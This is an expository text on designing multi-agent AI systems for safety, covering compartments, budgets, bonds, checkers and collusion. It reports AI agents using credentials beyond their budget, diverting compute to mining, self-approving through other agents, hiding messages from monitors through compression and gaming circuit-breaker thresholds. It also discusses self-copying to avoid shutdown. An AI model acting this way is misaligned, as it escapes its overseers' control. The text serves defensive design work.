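Even if labels fail and an attacker takes control of an agent, compartments limit what the attacker can reach. Suppose each of the firm's twelve agents keeps one store of data, and an attacker has an illustrative 2% chance of taking control of any given agent. If agents in a compartment share data freely, an attacker who controls one of them can reach every store in that compartment.

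A compartment of *m* agents contains at least one compromised agent with probability 1 − 0.98^*m*, so the expected number of exposed stores across the firm is 12 × (1 − 0.98^*m*). This is 12 × 0.215, or about 2.6, when all twelve agents share; 12 × 0.059, or about 0.7, with four compartments of three; and 12 × 0.02, or 0.24, with full isolation.

Compartments also leave fewer links to watch. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, but four compartments of three contain only 12, and a gateway between every two compartments adds 6, for a total of 18 links. Three gateways were enough earlier because only finished work moved between teams, but the delivery team also has to send money and credits to the other teams.

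| Arrangement | Expected stores exposed | Links to watch |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve share | 2.6 | 66 |
| Two compartments of six | 1.4 | 31 |
| Three of four | 0.9 | 21 |
| Four of three | 0.7 | 18 |
| Six of two | 0.5 | 21 |
| Full isolation | 0.24 | None, or 66 gateways if every pair must still communicate |

Four compartments of three have the fewest links of any equal division in which every compartment can still reach every other. Smaller compartments expose less but need more gateways.

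The chance that the attacker controls at least one agent is 21.5% in every row, so none of these arrangements makes a break-in less likely. The chance of losing all twelve stores at once is also 21.5% with free sharing, but it falls to about 1 in 84,000 with four compartments.

The calculation assumes that agents fail independently and that gateways hold. If the gateways failed completely one time in ten, the expected loss with four compartments would rise from 0.7 to 0.9 stores, still far below 2.6. Shared weaknesses matter more. If a single flaw had a 2% chance of giving the attacker all twelve agents at once, the expected loss from it would be 0.24 stores in every row, and dividing the agents would not reduce it.

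### Narrow channels

A gateway can restrict how much information passes through it, as well as what kind. If an analysis agent may send the director only one bit per company, meaning buy or sell, the agent has to use that bit for its main conclusion. By this reasoning, narrow bandwidth makes a collective easier to understand, because the director has little to read and knows what matters.

But agents can also fit more into a narrow channel by compressing their messages. Compression removes whatever the recipient could have predicted. In a perfectly compressed message, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the message looks like random noise to anyone without the key. Good compression leaves almost none of the regular patterns that codebreakers look for. Suppose the analysis agents share a numbered list of 1,024 stock phrases. They can send any phrase in ten bits, but a monitor that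 sees 1011010010 can't tell which phrase it stands for without the list.

A designer can prevent some of this by fixing what the bits mean. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES are easy to interpret because each one answers a known question. The gateway must also limit the total number of bits sent over time, since twenty yes-or-no answers can encode any one of more than a million messages. A form with a few fixed fields is usually easier to check than free text with a strict length limit, but it leaves no place for anything its designer did not foresee, such as the footnote about a changed accounting year.

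## Limiting money, computing power and other value that parts exchange

Limits on what an agent can read do little if the agent can buy what the gateway blocks. In the imaginary firm, the analysis team receives only tables of figures, but an analysis agent with a payment card could buy the original filings from a data vendor, rent extra processors, or hire an outside agent to telephone companies. It would then be doing the sourcing team's work as well as its own without sending another team any forbidden messages. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents in a market may be able to buy the skills they lack, so a patchwork AGI might form without any agent in charge.

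Agents sometimes find resources that their budget does not cover. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 5, an Anthropic model, was doing AI research on a fixed budget. It found the credentials used for its own operation, which the researchers billed separately, and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It checked its balance before and after each request, and the balance did not change. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests. These had cost only 6 cents, but a larger sum would not have been charged to the budget either. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) mentions that Alibaba's ROME agent diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining unrelated to its task.

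An agent can also give away something of value, such as computing power, without handing over access to it. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses its organization's processors to test official software. An outsider persuades the agent to train the outsider's model on those processors. The agent never reveals a password, so a filter for leaked credentials would not catch this. To stop it, the system has to check whose job the agent is doing as well as which tools it uses.

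An agent that earns money could eventually do without its owner's budget. It would first have to earn at least what it spends on models, tools, servers, fees and failed attempts, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an agent that made about $200 in a week from 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running that model for a week would cost about $168, so such an agent could roughly cover its costs. Its host could still switch it off, unless it rented other servers and copied itself faster than people could remove the copies.

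Qu and colleagues thought agents were still poor at earning money, partly because leading agents succeeded at only about 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index test. That evidence is out of date, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3%. An owner can keep control by having clients pay into an account that only people can draw on. In the firm, this would mean transferring the bank account from delivery's agents to the director.

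### Budgets that shrink down the chain

Agents that hire other agents need a budget that covers the whole chain. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. Nobody had set a limit, and the bill came to $47,000. Under the paper's remedy, the budgets an agent gives its helpers may not total more than its own. If delivery has 1,000 credits for a report and keeps 100 in reserve, it might give 300 to sourcing, 200 to extraction and 400 to analysis. If analysis then hires two outside agents, their pay comes out of the 400.

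Muruaga's system, which keeps access from growing along a chain of agents, also keeps other quantities from growing, such as the number of irreversible actions and the number of times agents may pass a task on.

In one of Ye and Tan's tests, three agents researched 50 topics, and their budgets never added up to more than the total budget. But one agent used 56,000 tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge) against a budget of 40,000 before the software stopped it. The software gets the token count for a request only when the request is finished, so a single large request can exceed a budget.

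In another test, on 70 programming problems, agents with limits used 90% fewer tokens and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% without limits. The difference in success was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The limited agents also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, so the token budget may explain only part of the reduction in tokens.

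Budgets can also fail because the software tracks spending incorrectly. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed overruns from 21 open-source projects, which shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. Overspending can happen when several agents check a shared balance at the same moment. If 100 credits remain, two agents can each see 100 and spend 80, or 160 in total. When Khan reproduced this fault, the agents overspent in all 30 runs, but they never overspent with a lock that let only one agent use the balance at a time.

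A stricter system sets aside a cautious estimate of the cost before each request and refuses any request that the budget can't cover. Khan's default version reserved four to six times the actual cost, which would leave a lot of money idle in a prepaid account. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a further problem with refunds. If a helper takes too long, the agent that delegated the work may reclaim the money and spend it on a replacement, but the first helper may still finish late and charge for its work.

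### How far trouble can spread

A budget caps what each agent spends, but the spending can still cause problems elsewhere. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. Its permeability is how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. Agents in a fully permeable economy simply take part in the human economy, while a fully sealed economy would be useless. Tomašev and colleagues argue that people are on course to create a highly permeable agent economy by accident, and recommend designing its boundaries deliberately.

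Automated trading programs probably triggered the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy before anyone had time to react.

A separate currency could slow the spread. Agents would pay one another in credits, and people would supervise the exchange of credits for ordinary money. Suppose the firm's credits buy only processor time, and the director must approve any exchange beyond the first €1,000 each day. However high the agents bid against one another overnight, at most €1,000 leaves the bank account before the director can step in. *Virtual Agent Economies* also draws on local community currencies, which can strictly limit exchange or forbid it. Using several such currencies could help keep a failure in one group of agents from reaching the others.

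Agents can get around separate currencies by bartering. For example, an analysis agent with spare processor credits could run a job for a sourcing agent in return for filings. Because no currency would change hands, the exchange desk would have nothing to approve.

A single firm also cannot set the permeability of the whole economy, because it depends on what everyone does. The firm may insist on credits, but its data vendors may accept only ordinary money, and rivals that let their agents pay directly will work faster. Clifford Chance's *roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) counted four major payment standards for agents that had appeared within a year. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out one of them, which links a record of what an agent is buying to a record of the payment. Both records can serve as evidence in a dispute. They make each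 purchase safer, but they also make it easier for agents to trade with strangers, which increases permeability.

### Rules for a market of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for a market partly open to the outside. Agents would get outside data through approved interfaces instead of browsing the web freely. People would check payments, messages and the results of running code before they affected the real world. Part of an agent's reward would depend on following safety rules, not just on speed and profit.

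The main difficulty has been called the leakage problem. As with a boxed AI, every channel that gives the market its economic value is also a possible route for harm. The email that delivers a report to the firm's client earns the fee, but it could also carry another client's secrets. Money meant for a data subscription could instead be used to rent a server for an unauthorized copy of an agent. Closing either channel would remove both the risk and the income.

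People at the gates can separate good uses from bad ones only if they have time to look. If each of the firm's twelve agents makes 200 requests a day and each check takes one minute, the checks take 40 hours a day, which is more than the firm's three people can do in a normal workday. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its human checkers.

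They would also divide the market into nested sub-markets. An agent in the sub-market for running code could not directly call an agent in the sub-market for data access. Its request would have to pass through a monitored and deliberately slow gateway. The delay gives monitors time to work and makes it harder for a group of agents to gain abilities suddenly. It also slows every legitimate request between sub-markets, so designers would want to put agents that constantly work together in the same one.

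Other limits would apply only when something looked wrong. If a group of agents took an unusual share of computing power, created new agents quickly or suddenly did much better on test tasks, the system could quarantine the group and impose strict quotas. Circuit breakers, an idea from stock exchanges, would respond to signs such as a sharp rise in transactions. They could start by raising one agent's costs or limiting its requests, and go as far as pausing all non-essential activity until someone found the cause.

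The designers must choose where to set these triggers. The firm's agents will trade far more than usual on a day when a hundred companies publish their results, and a circuit breaker that is too sensitive would shut the firm down when clients need it most. Agents with access to the trigger levels can stay just below them, so Tomašev and colleagues would hide the monitoring details from the agents.

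Some harms are too small to justify stopping anyone but add up across many agents. For these the authors propose a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for costs that their actions impose on others. Their example is a database that many agents search:

1. An agent wants to add a large amount of text, such as unverified summaries or passages that repeat what is already there.
2. The extra text would make every other agent's searches less accurate and more expensive.
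3. Before accepting the text, the system measures how similar it is in meaning to verified entries.
4. If the text is 95% redundant, the agent pays a high fee. If it is new and verifiable, the agent pays a low one.

The paper gives no formula. If the firm charged one credit for each percentage point of redundancy, the repetitive text would cost 95 credits, and text that was 10% redundant would cost 10. The agent would have a reason to leave out whatever was worth less to it than the fee.

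Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes useful and that each application would need its own way to estimate the value of information. At the firm, for example, if two extraction agents read the same debt from a filing, the second entry adds almost nothing new. But a fee on redundancy discourages this second reading, which could have caught the error that turned 40 million euros into 40 thousand.

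They also suggest tiny taxes on dealings between agents, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trades. If the tax were a hundredth of a credit per message, an agent that sends 50 messages for a job would pay half a credit, while one that sends 100 messages a second to wear down a negotiating partner would pay 3,600 credits an hour. They concede that such taxes have drawbacks. For instance, an agent would also pay when it asks another agent to confirm a doubtful figure.

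This proposal includes no measurements of how well its rules work or what resources they require. Tomašev and colleagues want developers to try several market designs, starting with narrow uses they can control.

### How large a bond must be

A bond is money that an agent or its owner deposits before a job and loses if the agent misbehaves. Tomašev and colleagues would require one for high-consequence tasks, partly to deter price-fixing and other collusion. An independent AI overseer would decide whether the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, and the lost bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

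Suppose misconduct brings a gain *g*, the overseer detects it with probability *q*, and a culprit who is caught forfeits a bond *b*. If the culprit keeps the gain even when caught, misconduct is worth *g* − *qb* on average, so the bond must be at least *g*/*q* to make it unprofitable. For a gain of 100 and a 20% chance of detection, that is 100/0.2, or 500. If a culprit who is caught must also return the gain, the minimum bond falls to *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*, or 400 in this example.

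The chance of detection depends on the misconduct and on how people look for it. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing agent economies, assigns detection probabilities to several combinations of the two. The last column below shows *g*/*q* for each combination, given a gain of 100.

| Misconduct | Check | Chance of detection | Smallest bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping in a different output | Comparing digital fingerprints of the output | Nearly 100% | About 100 |
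| Subtly changing the meaning | Comparing digital fingerprints of the output | Nearly 0 | No practical bond is enough |
| Subtly changing the meaning | Having several agents do the same task | 33–67% | 149–303 |
| Subtly changing the meaning | Human review | 70–90% | 111–143 |
| Manipulating the use of resources | Human review | 20–40% | 250–500 |

Better detection therefore reduces the bond that honest agents have to post. But overestimating the chance of detection is dangerous. If the real chance is 10% instead of 20%, a bond of 500 deters only gains of up to 50.

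A fixed bond also becomes too small as an agent handles more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a stake that grows with the business an agent handles. A good reputation gives the agent future income to protect, but it also brings in more money that the agent could steal. Reputation does little to deter theft if a disgraced agent can easily return under a new name.

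Suppose an agent could steal half the money it handles, earns a 10% fee for honest work, and can replace its identity for free. Suppose also that it must lock up a stake, at a cost of 5% of the stake, and always loses the stake if it steals. For each euro handled, with a stake of *k* euros, the agent gains 0.50 − *k* from theft and 0.10 − 0.05*k* from honest work. The two are equal when *k* is about 0.42, so in the short run theft pays better unless the stake exceeds about 42 cents per euro handled. The stake can be smaller if the agent expects enough future income from a good reputation.

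Bonds of this size shut out newcomers and small firms. A newcomer with savings of 200 cannot post 500, however honest it is. If it posts the 200, a 20% chance of detection deters cheating only for gains of up to 40, so clients can trust it only with small jobs. An established company with 5,000 to spare can post bonds for ten of the larger jobs at once.

The exclusion gets worse the longer a bond is locked up. At an interest rate of 8% a year, locking up 500 costs less than 1 for a week but 40 for a year, and some misconduct takes a year to come to light, as when a forecast turns out to rest on altered figures. If the overseer also wrongly punishes 1% of honest jobs, that adds an average of 5 per job. An honest agent would then lose money on any job that paid less than 45. Gatta and colleagues similarly find that the cost of locked-up money makes honest work less attractive, and they suggest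 paying a return on it.

A bond deters only someone who cares about losing it. Ye and Tan note that most agents today exist for a single task, so penalizing them later is pointless. The bond mainly influences the owner, who can choose agents more carefully and supervise them better. It does not directly deter an agent that pursues something other than its owner's money.

### Spending limits that depend on tests

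*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes basing an agent's spending limit on how reliably it behaves under pressure. The agent takes three main tests. The first measures whether it still follows its instructions when they are compressed into fewer words. In the second, it answers questions over five turns, ending with a made-up claim that it should reject. In the third, it faces ethical dilemmas with added conflicting considerations and false institutional pressure.

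An agent's lowest test score sets its tier, because strength in one area doesn't protect against failure in another. Suppose a limit of €1,000 requires at least 0.5 on every test and a limit of €10,000 requires 0.8. An agent that scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 gets the €1,000 limit. Agents in low tiers may do small, pre-approved tasks. Those in higher tiers may also make their own contracts, create other agents and eventually modify themselves.

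Scores lose value over time, so an agent must retake the tests to keep its tier. At an illustrative decay rate of 0.1 a month, a score of 0.90 counts as 0.67 after three months. Agents also face random audits, and any change to an agent's underlying model cancels its certificate. An agent may pass work only to another agent that has qualified for that work, and the first agent remains liable if the second fails.

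The limit applies to an agent's exposure, which Baxi defines as the total penalties the agent could owe under its current contracts. The actual harm may be much greater, since a report with a €500 penalty clause could lead a client to lose millions. The scheme also covers only tasks that a machine can check. Extraction's tables might qualify, but the strategic advice in a client report would not, unless a person took responsibility for it.

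Baxi gives a proof that agents would earn more by becoming more robust than by becoming more capable. But the proof assumes that all agents in a tier share the work equally, whatever their skill. Clients who can recognize a better forecast will pay more for it, so becoming more capable would still be profitable.

The economy's safety can fall as it grows even if every agent follows the rules, contrary to another of Baxi's theorems. Baxi measures safety as the average of each agent's weakest score, weighted by exposure. Suppose the existing agents average 0.9 with a total exposure of 10. If a newcomer scores 0.6, passes the threshold for its tier and takes on an exposure of 5, the average falls to (0.9 × 10 + 0.6 × 5)/15 = 0.8.

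The proof is wrong because it shows only that the newcomer adds a non-negative amount to the average's numerator. The newcomer also adds to the denominator, so any score below the current average lowers the average. The theorem can also fail without newcomers. If every agent's score decays from 0.90 to 0.85 and the tier requires only 0.80, they all keep their limits while the average falls by 0.05.

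Admitting only newcomers that match the current average would prevent the first failure, but it would exclude agents that are safe enough for small jobs. The thresholds support the weaker guarantee that the average never falls below the lowest score that allows an agent any exposure. An operator could also set a higher minimum for the average and limit newcomers' exposure to maintain it. Keeping the average in the example at 0.85 or above would limit the newcomer's exposure to 2.

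Total risk can grow even when the average score rises. If each agent's exposure is multiplied by how far its score falls short of 1, the original agents have a total shortfall of 1. The newcomer with a score of 0.6 raises this to 3. A newcomer with a score of 0.95 and the same exposure would improve the average but still raise the total to 1.25. Baxi's limits apply to each agent separately, so an owner who registers ten copies of an agent gets ten limits. To cap the total, the operator would need a budget for the whole economy that the agents' combined limits could not exceed, similar to the one Ye and Tan apply to a single project.

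## Using parts with different information to check one another

Limits on access and spending would not stop an extraction agent from misreading a debt of 40 million euros as 40 thousand. Another agent or a person has to check the figure, and the check does little good if the checker makes the same mistake.

### What a good checker lacks

Organizations have long divided sensitive jobs so that nobody can finish one alone, a practice accountants call separation of duties. The people who check the work are useful partly because of something they don't know or can't do. An auditor did not prepare the accounts, and so has no mistakes of their own in them to defend. A blind reviewer does not know who wrote a paper, so the author's reputation can't influence the review. A second signatory cannot pay out money without the first.

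Adding a second agent does not by itself divide a job. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes replicating authority, where each of several agents can act alone, from separating it, where they must act together. Suppose an attacker has an independent 2% chance of taking over each of two delivery agents. The attacker can steal money about 4% of the time if either agent can pay a bill alone, but only 0.04% of the time if both must approve.

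Software can enforce such a division. In *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, nobody can approve a version they wrote. But a rule that only checks whether the author and approver have different names is easy to get around. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes a warning that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". One delivery agent could ask another to submit a payment, then approve that payment itself.

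Designers must also decide how much power to give a checker. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) found that a reviewer with authority to overturn decisions can spoil correct ones as well as fix wrong ones. Suppose an agent gets 90 out of 100 decisions right. If a reviewer corrects 5 of the 10 mistakes but overturns 9 of the right decisions, only 86 end up right. Giving reviewers an explicit menu of actions stopped one of two models from spoiling correct decisions, but that model then turned down useful corrections too.

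### A drafter, a fact-checker and a critic

In *Artificial Organisations*, William Waites of the University of Southampton describes a document-writing system built on separation of duties. Three of its seven agents write and check the text.

| Agent | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Assignment, sources and earlier feedback | Writes and revises the draft |
| Corroborator | Assignment, sources and draft | Passes the draft as substantiated or rejects it as fabricated |
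| Critic | Assignment and draft | Scores the draft from 0 to 100 |

The Critic sees a draft only after the Corroborator has passed it, and a score of 85 is normally enough for acceptance. Otherwise the draft goes back to the Composer with written comments. Both checkers can block a draft, but neither rewrites it. The Critic has no tool for opening the sources.

Waites hides the sources from the Critic because a reader who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that the draft doesn't present it. In the imaginary firm, an accountant who has read all the filings might understand a report that would confuse the client.

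The main results come from different subsets of the work:

| Measure | Result | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Projects completed | 327 (69%) | 474 projects |
| Drafts classed as fabricated | 381 (52%) | 733 reviewed documents |
| Average number of iterations | 4.3 | 154 projects |
| Average rise in the Critic's score | 24.9 points, or 79% | 98 projects |

Of the other projects, 86 failed, 60 were aborted by users or the system, and one was still running. A completed project cost 29 cents on average.

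One unsupported claim is enough for rejection, so the 52% does not mean that the Composer invented half of what it wrote. Waites takes the nearly even split between acceptance and rejection as a sign of genuine quality control, but a checker that tossed a coin would produce the same split. Somebody outside the system would have to check a sample of the Corroborator's verdicts to find out how often it was right.

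The rise in scores is also hard to interpret. Averaging percentage gains gives a lot of weight to drafts that start with low scores. A 25-point rise is a 100% gain for a draft that starts at 25, but a 42% gain for one that starts at 60. The system also keeps revising until a score is high enough, so even if the Critic gave scores at random, the last one would tend to be higher than the first.

### Six rejections and a refusal

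In the first of the paper's two case studies, the system tried to describe its own memory, and the Corroborator rejected six projects in a row. One draft described comprehensive tracking of where each document came from, but the documentation mentioned no record linking the documents together. Another claimed that agents routinely used labels on past work to decide what to read, although the agents had no tool for searching those labels. A third treated a user's one-time instruction as the system's normal behaviour.

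Three further projects then resolved the problem by improving the documentation, without changing the software. Waites notes that some of the rejected claims described abilities the system really had, so the Corroborator's verdict of "fabricated" covers true statements that the sources don't support.

In the second case, the task was impossible. The Composer had to summarize the themes, main authors and conceptual frameworks of a literature review, but its source was only the transcript of a partly failed search, with titles, authors' names and snippets of text. It made five attempts:

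1. It invented themes and frameworks, and the Corroborator rejected them.
2. It pointed out that the source did not fit the task and asked for clarification. The Corroborator rejected this as well.
3. It listed the papers as a bibliography. The Corroborator passed this, but the Critic gave it 28 because it was not the summary requested.
4. It refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives. The Critic gave this 85.
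5. It expanded the refusal with ways to prevent such mismatches, and scored 92.

Waites argues that the structure made honesty the best strategy, because one checker blocked invention and the other gave a bare list a low score. The Composer's instructions forbade fabrication and every agent's instructions said to admit uncertainty, so the paper's claim that nobody had instructed the agents to behave like this is only partly true. The system also had access to Waites's theory of institutions, and the Critic praised the refusal as "institutional design working correctly". An agent in an earlier project had moved towards refusal without seeing the theory, so the theory is probably not the whole explanation.

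The study had no comparison group, such as a single agent given the same tasks or a Critic that could open the sources but was told not to, so the results can't show that hiding the sources helped. Claude 4.5 models filled every role, and the system's own Critic gave all the quality scores. The system also wrote the paper about itself, under Waites's direction, over roughly 500 projects. Waites acknowledges the lack of controls and presents the results as a reason to run proper experiments.

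### When two checkers miss the same errors

The Composer and Corroborator come from the same model family, so a passage that misleads one may well mislead the other. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the misses are correlated, the joint rate is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

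where *p* is the miss rate of each checker and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%.

| Correlation | Errors that both miss, per 1,000 | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 72 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 60% |
| 1 | 200 | 100% |

One checker alone would miss 200. The second removes 160 of these if it is independent, but only 80 if the correlation is 0.5.

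Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, their nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

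Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed about the sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Models' errors may become more correlated as the models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models' answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

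A model that judges another model's answers will mark a mistake as correct if it would make the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which models marked answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

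*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of agents' work and found that, on average, their errors overlapped by only 16% for research tasks and 21% for programming. For comparison, two independent checkers that each err on 20% of items would share 11% of their combined errors, and two with a correlation of 0.5 would share 43%. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the other two too lenient, which may explain why they made different errors. Correlation evidently varies a lot with the task, so a figure from one kind of work is a poor guide to another.

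The firm would therefore need to measure how often its checker accepts errors its agents actually make, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends. A checker can have high overall accuracy and still miss these errors. If the extraction agents get 5% of figures wrong, a checker that approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches none of the errors.

### Using a different model

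The simplest remedy is to have a different model do the checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models improved results most when they checked answers from models in another family and least when they checked their own. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Checking worked better in mathematics and logic puzzles than in tests of factual knowledge, where verifying an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

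A model can review its own work slightly better in a new session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a new session and 21.7% when it reviewed the work a second time in the session that had produced it. However, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the review in a new session.

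Song then added reviewers from other companies. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). In the mixed pair, Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, including 35 that both found. Both reviews missed 65 errors, compared with the roughly 54 expected if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was roughly 0.3.

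This does not prove that the gain came from the difference between the models. GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer, and the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A small Gemini model scored lower than Claude did when Claude reviewed its own work. Song also counted matches with a program that nobody checked by hand, and the headline comparison used some of the better runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30–43%.

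Outside models also make mistakes because of gaps in their own knowledge. These gaps caused about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms, most of which were claims that real features or tools did not exist. Claude was better at reviewing code, and GPT-5.4 was better at reviewing tutorials.

The evidence from panels is less favourable. In Kohli's test, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (0.39) than between models from the same company (0.44), and the panel of nine scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, because a model from another family can catch more of a worker's errors than the worker would, even if a panel of such models scores little better than its best member.

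### When the task itself misleads everyone

Different models can make the same mistake because they work from the same instructions. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated this with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs, written with five agent tools in three programming languages, on a million test inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

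Many programs contained the same error. The specification called for the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger. The specification was ambiguous in other places.

Redundancy still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when three programs voted on each answer. One very faulty program accounted for over half of the original average, and two better ones could easily outvote it. Voting did not remove the shared error, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

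Instructions may also mislead checkers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge were wrong in many of the same places. The paper suggests several possible causes, including judges that read the marking rules too literally and rules that left some conventions unstated. If so, clarifying the rules might help more than adding another judge.

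### Using different evidence

A checker can also have evidence that the worker lacked, or work without seeing an answer that might sway it. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. One agent answers a question from a set of documents, another breaks the answer into small factual questions, and a third answers those from the documents without seeing the original answer. During training, any mismatch counts against the whole answer. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 57% to 85% on a test of whether answers are supported by their source.

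The same model played all three roles, so a checker does not have to be a different model for the method to work. But the main experiments varied the training and the rewards, not whether the checker could see the answer, so they do not show how much of the gain came from hiding it. Song instead hid the original request from the outside reviewers. The two weaker models scored 2 to 3 points higher when the reviewers could not see the request, and the strongest did not improve, but these differences are small and Song did not test their significance.

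Hiding an answer from a checker does not supply missing evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten models judged claims from identical packets of evidence, and each left some claims undecided that had a definite answer. The packets may have lacked evidence the models needed, in which case using a different model would not help. Dividing evidence among several checkers can also lead the group to a wrong conclusion, because no member sees all the facts.

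The misread debt shows what each type of checker can catch. An agent that sees only the finished table can reject 40 thousand euros if the figure looks absurd for a company of that size, but it can't find the true figure. An agent that sees both the filing and the table may glance at them and accept the figure. A second agent that reads the filing without seeing the table will catch a careless mistake. But if the filing says "in thousands of euros" only in a note on another page, two copies of the same model may both miss it.

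An ordinary program does not read the way a language model does, but it tests only what its author thought to test. For example, checking that the company's assets equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity would catch a single wrong figure. But if the agent missed the note that amounts are in thousands, every amount will be too small by a factor of a thousand and the two sides will still balance.

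Last year's accounts or a call to the company would reveal the mistake, because neither depends on how an agent read this year's filing. The person in sourcing can't call about every figure, so the firm might have them call only when two separate readings disagree. But both readers could make the same mistake, so the firm would also have to check a random sample of the figures on which they agree.

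## How separated parts can still act together

Two extraction agents can miss the same note without agreeing to, but agents can also collude by hiding each other's errors. Suppose the firm rewards an analysis agent for each forecast that passes review and rewards the checker for each review it finishes. Both do well if the checker approves everything. Drexler's plan to have some AI models criticize the proposals of others works only if designers can prevent such collusion.

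### Conditions that help and hinder collusion

Drexler listed conditions that make collusion easier and paired each with a condition that disrupts it. His 2019 version, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, had five pairs. His later adaptation, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds a pair on communication.

| Makes collusion easier | Disrupts collusion | Effect of compartments |
|---|---|---|
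| Few actors | Many actors | None; the firm still has twelve agents |
| The plot works even if some refuse | The plot fails unless everyone joins | Little, unless separate parts can block each other's work |
| Similar actors with shared histories and aims | Diverse actors, some with opposed aims | Members see different things, but copies of one model remain copies |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Direct |
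| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others can barely observe | Hides some actions but does not stop the repetition |
| Everyone knows how things stand | Agents lack this shared knowledge | Partial; agents may know a lot about each other from training |

Compartments mainly change the condition Drexler added last. They can make the first condition worse. If only one analysis agent and one delivery agent see the finished forecast, a plot to falsify it needs just two members.

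Drexler argues that ordinary engineering already favors the middle column. Designers have reason to use competing proposals and varied critics. A fixed model that starts each problem without memories makes a series of one-off decisions, but agents that keep notes between jobs lose the protection of starting fresh.

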